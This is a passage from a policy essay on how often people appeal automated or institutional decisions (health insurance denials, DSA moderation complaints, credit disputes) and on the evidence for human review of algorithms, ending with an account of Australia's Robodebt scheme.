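People rarely appeal denied claims in plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports about 85 million denied in-network claims and 262,982 appeals, or 0.3%. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials by KFF's calculation, although its published counts give 63%. The claims were filed after treatment, and only 5% of the recorded reasons for denial concerned medical necessity, so many of the denials were probably billing problems that patients left to the clinic. A clinic can also file a new claim instead of appealing. The old claim still counts as denied even if the insurer pays the new one, so the figures miss some corrections.

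KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) examined figures that the largest insurers published for 2025. It found that 67% of appealed denials were overturned in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in marketplace plans. The Medicare Advantage figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so the drop from the earlier 80.7% does not show that reviewers became stricter. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so the share of denials that people appealed in 2025 is unknown.

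### Platform complaints

Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to platforms since the DSA took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog's tally of the platforms' filings, gives a higher rate for the second half of 2025, when platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome. TikTok reversed 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. YouTube also accounted for most of the 1.65 million suspensions that platforms imposed for manifestly unfounded complaints, and the risk of suspension may deter some users with valid complaints.

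The share of decisions that people contest is harder to determine. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that TikTok reported 259 million moderation actions on its own initiative for that half-year but entered only 169 million in the EU's public database. Its 15.4 million complaints therefore amount to between 6% and 9% of its decisions, depending on which total is used.

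| System | Decisions challenged | Challenges that succeed | All decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Marketplace plans, 2024 | 0.3% | 34–37% | 0.1% |
| TikTok in the EU, second half of 2025 | 6–9% | 46.2% | 3–4% |

Article 20 of the DSA requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids platforms from making those decisions solely by automated means. TikTok would need about 257,000 staff hours, or nearly 300 people working full time for six months, to give each of its 15.4 million complaints one minute of a person's time. A company of its size can afford that. But the rule sets no minimum time, and software may still prepare the decision. If a supervisor approved the software's recommendations in batches, the platform could cite human involvement even though the user's review was nominal.

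### Disputes that a machine handles

American credit agencies have automated much of their handling of disputes. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an agency must investigate a disputed entry free of charge, usually within 30 days. The three big agencies use a shared system, e-OSCAR, that reduces a consumer's complaint to a short code and sends it to the bank or other company that reported the debt. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, found that the agencies passed on about 85% of disputed items in this way, generally without the documents that consumers had sent as proof. If the bank's records contain the mistake, checking the entry against them will not reveal it.

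People can still win such disputes. In a study the Federal Trade Commission reported in 2012, researchers helped 1,001 consumers check their credit reports. Of these consumers, 262 disputed something that might have affected their credit, and the credit reporting agencies changed the reports of 206 (79%).

Results were much worse for people who complained to the CFPB, many of whom had already tried a dispute. The credit reporting agencies reported giving relief in nearly 25% of those complaints in 2019 but in less than 2% in 2021. They had largely stopped giving full answers where they suspected that a third party, such as a credit repair firm, had written the complaint. This is one of the clearer cases of erosion, because the agencies' answers got worse without any change in the right to complain.

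### Who appeals

In a 2023 KFF survey, only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance filed a formal appeal. Many did not know what they were entitled to. Just 40% believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or independent medical expert. The share was 34% for marketplace plans, 45% for Medicaid and 58% for Medicare.

Having someone to help with an appeal may matter as much as knowing the rules. A doctor or hospital can appeal for a Medicare Advantage patient, and a hospital waiting to discharge the patient has its own reasons to do so. Appeal rates also vary widely between insurers, from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, to 19.9% at CVS. Refused borrowers and rejected job applicants have nobody with a financial interest in their appeals, so their appeal rate would probably be lower than the 11.5% in Medicare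 Advantage.

### The selection problem

Insurers reversed 80.7% of the Medicare Advantage denials that patients appealed in 2024. That rate covers only appealed denials, so we can't tell from it how many of the roughly 3.6 million unappealed ones were wrong. The number could be zero if patients appealed every denial they deserved to overturn, or about 2.9 million if the unappealed denials were wrong as often as insurers reversed the appealed ones.

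*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services, examined a random sample of denials from the first week of June 2019, including ones that nobody had appealed. Coding experts checked 247 denials by 15 large insurers against Medicare's coverage rules, and doctors reviewed the cases that depended on medical need. They estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met the rules, with a margin of error from 8.9% to 19.3%. Within three months, insurers had reversed only 2.8% of all denials as wrong, or about a fifth of the mistakes.

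In KFF's data for 2019, people appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. Out of 1,000 denials, they would appeal 75 and win at least 60. The inspectors found that insurers had reversed every wrong denial in the sample that anyone appealed, so the uncorrected mistakes, about 105 in 1,000, would all be among the 925 denials that nobody appealed, an error rate of about 11%. Applying the 80% success rate to those 925 denials would give 740 mistakes. The two sources cover different groups of insurers and the inspectors' sample is small, but even at the top of their range, the error rate among denials that nobody appealed is only about 20%.

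The same sample gives a rare measurement of the correction rate, which was roughly 21%, over four times the 4.8% in the invented lender example. Since r was close to 1, better reviewers would have made little difference. The correction rate was higher, about 35%, for wrongly denied payments, where a clinic had already treated the patient and was seeking payment.

Reversal rates are also a poor basis for ranking. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compares three kinds of care after a hospital stay, using the inspectors' figures for June 2024. The last column is the product of the other two.

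| Care requested | Denials appealed | Appeals won | All denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Appeals overturned a fairly similar share of all denials in each row, even though the reversal rates for appealed denials were 95% and 36%. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the insurer thinks it made a mistake. An insurer that upholds a denial has to send it to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating, so the insurer may prefer to give in. The patient may also have supplied a missing document.

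The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that 97% of appealed skilled nursing denials by naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth, were overturned. The inspectors reasonably concluded that some patients had wrongly missed out on care, and were reasonably concerned about those who did not appeal. A 2023 class action against UnitedHealth went further and alleged that naviHealth's algorithm had a 90% error rate, on the grounds that over 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but the reversal rate among appealed denials cannot by itself establish the algorithm's overall error rate.

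TikTok, by contrast, reversed more decisions than its stated accuracy implies were wrong. According to Social Media Today, its automated systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, and TikTok says 97.6% of automated decisions were correct. Even using the larger count of 259 million actions, a 2.4% error rate implies 6.2 million mistakes. But TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, and most users never complained. Complaints about human decisions may account for some of the difference. Any remaining difference would mean that TikTok either overstates its accuracy or reverses correct decisions.

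Default decisions also distort the figures from outside bodies. By the blog's count, platforms lost 85.5% of out-of-court disputes. At Appeals Centre Europe, they lost 88% of disputes when default decisions are included, but 59% of those in which the Centre saw the content.

### Getting more mistakes corrected

Making appeals free and simple is the usual remedy for a low c, but simplicity may matter less than it seems. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month randomised experiment in a Reddit forum with over 29 million members. Banned users in one group had to answer extra questions about their behaviour and the forum's rules before a moderator would see their appeal. About 70% gave up, yet moderators granted roughly as many appeals as in the group that used the ordinary process, so most of those who gave up apparently had little chance of success. This is encouraging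 for people who design appeal forms, but a sick patient may abandon a long form even if her case is strong.

Medicare Advantage removes one of the points where people drop out of the appeals process. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to the independent reviewer. Marketplace patients have to ask for an outside review, and they did so after only about 4% of failed appeals. The inspectors have suggested that automatic review also makes insurers examine the first appeal more carefully, which might help explain why insurers reverse 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage and only 43% in marketplace plans. The plans differ in many other ways, so this is suggestive at best, but it is the most promising evidence that the design of an appeal can raise the reversal rate.

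Groups can increase the number of challenges. User groups helped make March 2026 the busiest month for Appeals Centre Europe. The Centre had nine times as many eligible disputes as in April 2025, although it had also started to cover Instagram and suspended accounts between those dates. More disputes do not guarantee more corrections, as the credit agencies' treatment of third-party complaints shows.

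Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues, in *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making*, want platform workers to use Article 22 to gain a say in how automated systems manage them. They point out that a company cannot make workers sign away the right to contest a decision. If a group got a bad rule changed, workers who never complained would also benefit, as they can from a class action. No one has yet measured how often either happens.

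An ombudsman helps mainly with r. A refused borrower in Britain can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and its decision binds the lender if she accepts it. But she has to complain to the lender first, so the service doesn't help people who never challenge a decision. To reach them, Britain's financial regulator requires firms to look for the root causes of complaints and, in its guidance, tells them to consider customers who may have had the same problem without complaining.

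Compulsory reopening would turn that guidance into a duty, and in theory it is more effective than any other remedy discussed here. In the earlier example, out-of-date data caused 2,000 of the lender's 5,000 wrong refusals. If people challenge both kinds of error equally often, 96 of the 240 refusals corrected through ordinary challenges would involve the bad data. If just one of those 96 led the lender to reopen every case with the same fault, the lender would correct all 2,000, as well as the 144 other errors found through ordinary challenges. The correction rate would rise from 4.8% to 43%, the rate at which the machine would match human staff who are wrong in 3% of refusals.

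This works only for mistakes with a common cause that someone can trace. It would not find a paid bill that one shop wrongly reported as a default. Still, the American inspectors found examples of both parts of the process. One insurer had denied radiotherapy because its system misread the authorised dates. It reversed the denial and then fixed the system, which helps later patients but not those it had already turned down. Other insurers discovered mistakes while preparing files for the inspectors and reversed those denials, although the inspectors had asked only for the files. Australia went furthest when it refunded victims of Robodebt, its unlawful automated welfare debts, including people who had never appealed.

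### Colorado's "commercially reasonable" review

Colorado's new act, by contrast, lets a company refuse some reviews. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, a person who receives an adverse decision can ask for meaningful human review only where it is "commercially reasonable". That condition is financial, whereas the earlier act's condition, technical feasibility, excused companies from very few reviews because a person can nearly always look at a file.

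It might mean that a review has to be worth its cost to the company. If half an hour of an employee's time costs $20 and a sound loan earns several hundred dollars, it makes sense for the lender to review a plausible complaint. An employer that has already filled a vacancy earns nothing by reconsidering the woman with the unusual job title, even though she may have lost far more than the loan applicant. On this reading, rejected job applicants would have the weakest claim to a review.

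American commercial law often uses the phrase to mean what sensible businesses in the same trade do. That meaning would be better for applicants if most employers offered reviews, but worthless in an industry where none did.

Either way, the limit could tighten just as people begin to use their rights. If better notices raised the share of notified people who challenge from 10% to 50%, the lender's reviews would rise from 8,000 to 40,000, and it could argue more convincingly that it could not afford them. If it then turned down half the requests from wrongly refused people, r would fall from 60% to 30%. The lender would correct 600 mistakes instead of 240, but it would correct 1,200 if it had to review every request.

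Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so a rejected applicant cannot ask a court to decide what is reasonable. The attorney general must usually give the company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The company could therefore refuse the applicant a review and grant it only if the attorney general objects.

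## What human reviewers change

Both kinds of law depend on human reviewers, who assess a case before the decision goes out or review it after a complaint. Most research covers assessment before the decision. Researchers show people a machine's recommendation, sometimes a bad one, and record whether they follow it.

### Recruiters, bankers and officials

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. First, 528 members of the public did timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. Each professional then made 12 choices between pairs of these "applicants",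 and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well. A third of the professionals chose unaided, a third had a tool that took gender and nationality into account, and a third had a "fair" tool that ignored both.

The discriminatory tool strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the professionals who used it that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They were still as likely to follow it as their colleagues were to follow the fair tool, and its discrimination carried over into their choices. The professionals agreed with either tool about 55% of the time. Random choices would have matched it about half the time, so even fairly light reliance was enough to pass the bias on. The fair tool reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and they could overrule the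 tool to choose them.

The design made good oversight difficult. The discriminatory tool already had every fact about the applicants that the professionals saw, so they had no new information with which to correct it. Following it could also pay better, because it predicted more accurately than the fair tool (about 92% against 85%, on the data the researchers used to build them). Real employers face the same conflict between accuracy and fairness. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override.

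A more recent experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), found much heavier reliance on AI advice. In it, 528 people screened CVs of matched quality. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose candidates of all races at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one race, they chose that race up to 90% of the time. The effect may have been so large because reviewers have little reason to reject the AI's recommendation when candidates are equally good.

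Dutch evidence is more encouraging. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran two experiments with citizens (605 and 904 participants) and a third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. This is a narrow test of automation bias, since people can defer too much to both. In the second experiment, participants also showed "selective adherence", following advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being judged. The civil servants didn't do this. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made them more careful, in which case the effect may not last.

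Green distinguishes two forms of automation bias: failing to act because the machine raised no alert, and following its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Neither training nor instructions to verify the output removed the bias in the studies he reviews. Explanations often didn't help either, and sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

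Besides deference, Green's case rests on evidence that people who do overrule machines often do it badly. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, mostly to detain defendants whose scores support release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. A high override rate therefore doesn't show that human review is working well.

Experience does not reliably teach people to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to do so even after they had used the algorithm repeatedly and had it explained to them. Walter (2023) concludes from similar evidence that organisations should use human monitors only for tasks where they have been shown to prevent harm.

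### The Allegheny screeners

The best field evidence that reviewers can help comes from a software fault. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-abuse hotline staff, who decide which calls to investigate, a tool that scored the risk to children from 1 to 20. If a child's score for the risk of ending up in care was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case. Because of the fault, the tool calculated some scores from wrong inputs, often zeros.

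*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the ones the tool should have shown. The data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's launch. Staff investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

They were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. The staff had apparently recognised need that the displayed score did not reflect.

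Unlike the recruiters and bankers, the screeners had the caller's account and could look the family up in the county's records, which held the correct history even when the tool had read it as zero. They had also done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who start after the tool's introduction will do as well. The same question applies to any organisation that automates and then replaces its experienced employees.

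This mistake was fairly easy to catch, however, because the correct data were available elsewhere. When a model weighs correct data badly, reviewers have no such discrepancy to find. Staff also still investigated more than half of the cases that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, although some may have warranted investigation for reasons that came up in the call.

The difference matters a great deal to a refused borrower. If her credit file lists a paid bill as a default, a reviewer who sees only that file and her score is in the position of the recruiters in the European experiment. A reviewer who can also ask her for the receipt is much closer to an Allegheny screener.

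Human reviewers may follow a wrong suggestion even when they have good evidence in front of them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

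### Dividing time by cases

Reviewers also need time to use the evidence they have. The average time for each case is

t = R × S / N

where R is the number of reviewers, S the seconds each of them works and N the number of cases. Ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on files have 216,000 seconds between them.

| Cases a day | Seconds per case with ten reviewers | Reviewers needed for five minutes per case |
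|---|---|---|
| 720 | 300 | 10 |
| 7,200 | 30 | 100 |
| 72,000 | 3 | 1,000 |

A lender that grows tenfold without hiring more reviewers moves from the first row to the second. A review that took five minutes now takes 30 seconds, even though the law has not changed and no manager has told anyone to hurry. The same calculation applies to a person who approves an AI agent's actions.

Cutting review time does more damage at some points than at others. If it takes two minutes to check whether an applicant has paid a bill, cutting the review from five minutes to three may do little harm. Cutting it from three minutes to one makes that check impossible, and even a conscientious reviewer will miss almost every error of that kind.

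In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed off the denials in batches. At that speed, the denials took about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of nearly 80 full-time doctors over the two months.

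Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that it had used the software to avoid the individual review by a doctor that state law requires. Cigna disputes this and describes the software as a simple way to check claims for certain low-cost procedures and pay doctors faster. If the reporting is right, the doctors could have added almost nothing to the software's accuracy in 1.2 seconds. That would not prove that any particular denial was wrong, since software can match tests to approved diagnoses accurately.

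A firm could respond to rising volume by reviewing fewer cases more carefully. Suppose 5% of the 7,200 refusals in the second row (360) are wrong, and a 30-second glance catches 5% of errors. Glancing at every refusal then catches 18 errors. If the ten reviewers instead spend five minutes on each of the 720 riskiest refusals, which contain half of the errors, and catch 60% of those, they catch 108 in the same working day, six times as many.

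The law discourages this, though. Under the British regulator's draft criteria, a decision would count as fully automated unless a human acts in that particular case, so the lender would owe the safeguards to each of the other 6,480 refused applicants. A lender that wants to avoid these duties therefore has a reason to choose the arrangement that catches fewer errors. One practical advantage of a regime that permits automation is that a lender can accept the duties and use its reviewers where they do the most good.

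### When the machine is better than the reviewer

In some fields, the machine now makes far fewer mistakes than the people who would check it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced the results of a study, published in *Science*, of a system that asks questions and orders tests before settling on a diagnosis. A Korean news report, 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the main figures. On 304 very hard published cases, the system was right 83% of the time. General physicians scored 36% with textbooks and the internet, and 22% without them. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

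The physicians were generalists, as the technology site TechCrunch pointed out, whereas in hospitals specialists or teams handle such hard cases. But even if specialists halved the gap on these cases, the system would still be well ahead. Microsoft has begun a clinical study in Boston with real patients.

The study compared the system with physicians working without it, so it does not measure what happens when a doctor reviews the system's diagnosis. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined that kind of question in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, an analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

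An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a reviewer overturns 60% of a lender's wrong refusals but also 5% of its correct ones. The table applies these rates to 10,000 refusals by machines of different accuracy.

| Machine's wrong refusals | She corrects | Correct refusals she overturns | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 450 | 850 |
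| 500 | 300 | 475 | 675 |
| 100 | 60 | 495 | 535 |

With the same skill throughout, the reviewer makes decisions more accurate when she checks the two weaker machines and less accurate when she checks the two better ones. This is because a good machine makes few errors for her to fix and many correct decisions that she can wrongly overturn. Her review leaves accuracy unchanged when the machine is wrong in about 7.7% of refusals.

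The table treats all errors as equally bad. If a wrong refusal does twice as much harm as a wrong approval, the break-even point falls to 4%. In medicine, overriding is less likely to help, because rejecting a wrong diagnosis does not supply the right one.

Once machines are very accurate, checking every decision beforehand is therefore a poor use of reviewers, but reviewing challenges is a better use of their time. In the earlier example, 1,000 refused applicants appealed, and the lender had wrongly refused 400 of them. The same reviewer would correct 240 of those refusals and mistakenly overturn only 30 correct ones. People who know that something is wrong are more likely to complain, so errors are far more common among appeals than among refusals in general. Appellants can also send evidence that the machine never had, such as a receipt. This is a strong argument for human intervention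 after a challenge, even where a human should not make the original decision.

A reviewer who is less accurate overall can still help by spotting a breakdown, as the Allegheny staff did, or by considering whether an applicant deserves an exception because he ran up his debts during an illness. Green doubts the value of having reviewers consider exceptions. He argues that if an algorithm leaves out something essential, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm, because people shown a score tend to give extra weight to whatever it measures. He is right about considerations that come up regularly, such as illness, but no designer can list every unusual circumstance in advance, and someone has to be able to consider those.

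### Evidence from outside the machine

Rules can try to make reviewers do more than approve the output, for example by requiring them to look at other evidence. California's SB 947 comes close to requiring this. From July 2027, it forbids employers to discipline or dismiss a worker based solely on an automated system's output. A human must corroborate the output, and the employer may not use it if that person can't do so or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

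The weakness is that a reviewer can corroborate the output of an automated decision system (ADS) with the same data that produced it. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), lets the reviewer use "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" or other relevant information. If a warehouse worker's broken scanner recorded 40 idle minutes, a reviewer who opens the log will see those minutes and can count them as corroboration. To discover the fault, she would have to speak to the worker or check the repair records, and the law requires neither.

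An earlier version of the bill was stronger. It required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for a June hearing. It also covered independent contractors, such as drivers whose accounts a platform deactivates, while the final law covers only employees.

Some employers may investigate properly anyway. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises that a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. This goes further than the statute, which lists these only as examples of what a reviewer may use. The advice is still sensible, because once the state shows that an employer used an automated system for a dismissal, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely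 primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The penalty is only $500 per violation, though the state can also seek remedies such as reinstatement. Workers cannot sue under the act.

Lack of time would be a poor excuse for skipping human review of dismissals. SmarterArticles reports that Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at its Baltimore warehouse between August 2017 and September 2018, roughly one per working day. At that rate, a manager could easily have interviewed each worker first. A lawyer for the company had written that its system generated such dismissals without supervisors' input, while Amazon maintained that supervisors could override it.

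### A judgement before the score

Hiding the machine's score until the reviewer has recorded her own view gives an employer evidence that she judged independently. The employer can also see whether she changed her mind after seeing the score and ask her why.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs of this kind on 199 people. Participants relied less on wrong recommendations when they had to think before taking the AI's advice, for instance by making their own decision first, than when they were only given explanations of the recommendations. They liked these designs least, so a firm that lets its staff choose the interface will probably lose the benefit.

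The method has two drawbacks. A reviewer who forms her own view needs as much time as she would without the machine, which removes most of the saving from automation. She may also cling to that view when the machine is right. The method therefore suits hiring and dismissal, where she can learn information missing from the machine's data, better than tasks where both use the same data and the machine is more accurate.

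### Planted errors and published rates

A lender can test its reviewers by adding refusals it knows are wrong to their queue. Airports test screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. The lender should also add refusals it knows are correct, because otherwise a reviewer who overturns everything would get a perfect score.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that people looking for objects on a screen missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the same holds for files, reviewers will miss a larger share of the machine's errors as it makes fewer of them, and planting errors would partly offset this by making errors more common.

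The test needs a reasonable number of cases. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors scores 60%, but her true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. With 200 planted errors, the range narrows to about seven points either way. At five minutes each, 200 cases take nearly 17 hours, so testing a team over several months makes more sense than judging one person in a week. The Parliament Magazine argues that the EU's AI Act should make tests of human oversight compulsory. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval for it, before they adopt an algorithm.

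Publishing override rates is cheaper, and would show outsiders where reviewers almost never disagree with the machine. But the rate doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. Two lenders might each overturn 200 of 10,000 refusals, a rate of 2%, where the first corrects 180 errors and reverses 20 correct refusals, and the second corrects 20 errors and reverses 180 correct refusals. A required minimum rate would make matters worse, because reviewers could meet it by overruling a good machine at random.

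Override rates are informative when read alongside the results of planted cases, and reviewers could use the same information. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the experiment with recruiters and bankers, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, used the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest to such a system who takes the blame when it fails. In a passage that SmarterArticles quotes, she writes that this person "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities". The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the technology.

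The lender's reviewer with 30 seconds per case is in this position. If she approves the refusal of a woman whose paid bill still appears as a default, the log will show her name beside the mistake, but not who bought the software, set the threshold or decided not to hire more staff. SB 947 creates a similar record by requiring the notice to a dismissed worker to state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. The employer would pay the fine but could still discipline the reviewer.

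Green adds that the promise of human review lets agencies describe the same tool in two ways. Austria's public employment service praised its jobseeker algorithm as objective and precise, but when people criticised it, the service called it only a "second opinion" that staff had to review. This lets the agency take credit when the algorithm works, while staff take the blame for its mistakes.

Blame can also make the reviewing worse. An Allegheny screener who drops a case labelled mandatory will face hard questions if the child comes to harm, but one who follows the label can blame the tool. If staff are held responsible only for overrides that go wrong, agreeing with the tool is safer for them. But De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability reduced automation bias. Reviewers who also had to answer for the errors they approved would have a reason to look for them, but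 this would be unfair unless they had the time and evidence to find them.

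## Three benefit systems, from notice to correction

Laboratory studies of reviewers end within hours, but three public benefit systems ran for months or years, and inquiries, auditors and judges have since worked out what went wrong in each. The agencies, in Australia, Michigan and the United Kingdom, all compared their records with another organisation's data, notified people whose records did not match and gave them a way to object. All three still wrongly penalised thousands of people. In Australia and the United Kingdom, the agency also treated a failure to reply as grounds for its final decision, so a person who overlooked the letter could lose money.

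### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the fortnights of the year and compared this average with what she had declared for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department inferred that she had under-reported her earnings.

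Suppose a student earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, a total of $26,000, and claimed benefits for the other half, when she truthfully declared no income. Averaging spreads the $26,000 across all 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. She owes nothing, because her annual income figure and her declarations are both correct. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the later public inquiry, notes on Austaxpolicy that the method was particularly unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

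Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, describes the letters, in which the department mentioned a difference between the tax office's income information and its own and asked the recipient to confirm or update her income. The student could check the annual figure, find it correct and still not know where the debt came from. The department may have sent nearly everyone a letter, but few could have used it to check the debt, so n in the formula was probably very low.

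She also had to rebut the department's inference, and if she failed, it demanded repayment. The debts went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so she might need payslips from a casual job she had left years before. The department took money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Debt collectors pursued some people, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025). By Beach's figures, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered $751 million from 381,000 of them.

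People could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review a debt. The Tribunal rejected averaging in many decisions, so r was probably high for people who reached it. Beach doesn't say how many did, so c is unknown, but even 10,000 successful appeals would have helped only about 2% of the 433,000 people.

The worse failure was that a successful appeal cleared one person's debt but did nothing for the next person with the same problem. The Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a 2024 speech by the tribunal's president, explains that the tribunal heard first-tier cases in private and did not publish its decisions. If the government had appealed to the second tier, the rulings would have become public. Instead, it accepted the individual losses and went on averaging. The public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt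 Scheme (2023), concluded that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a key ruling from 2017, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

Outside oversight also failed. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 after public criticism, but resumed it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman found in April that it was consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. It also found that another had misled colleagues in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. The commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

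Robodebt ended only after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government stopped basing debts on averages alone, and it later cancelled the earlier ones and refunded what people had paid. A class action filed that month brought $112 million in 2021 and up to $548.5 million more in June 2026. The administrators expect to make the last individual payments in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

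The press briefly interrupted the harm, and legal advice and litigation later stopped it. The safeguards had been weak from the start rather than eroding over time. People had to disprove their debts from the first letter, and the department could always keep its first-tier losses from becoming public.

### What a ban might have changed in Australia

A European-style ban might have helped in one way, by requiring the government to find or pass a law that authorised the automation. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Officials left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal and stated, falsely, that the way the government assessed income would not change. A bill would have given Parliament and outside lawyers a chance to notice the omission. But officials willing to mislead Cabinet could also have avoided the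 ban by having staff approve each debt and calling the decisions human.

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations. It wanted the government to suspend recovery of a debt while the person disputes it, explain its automated decisions in plain language and open its algorithms to independent experts. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* accepted 56 of the recommendations, some only in principle. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies deal with the Ombudsman.

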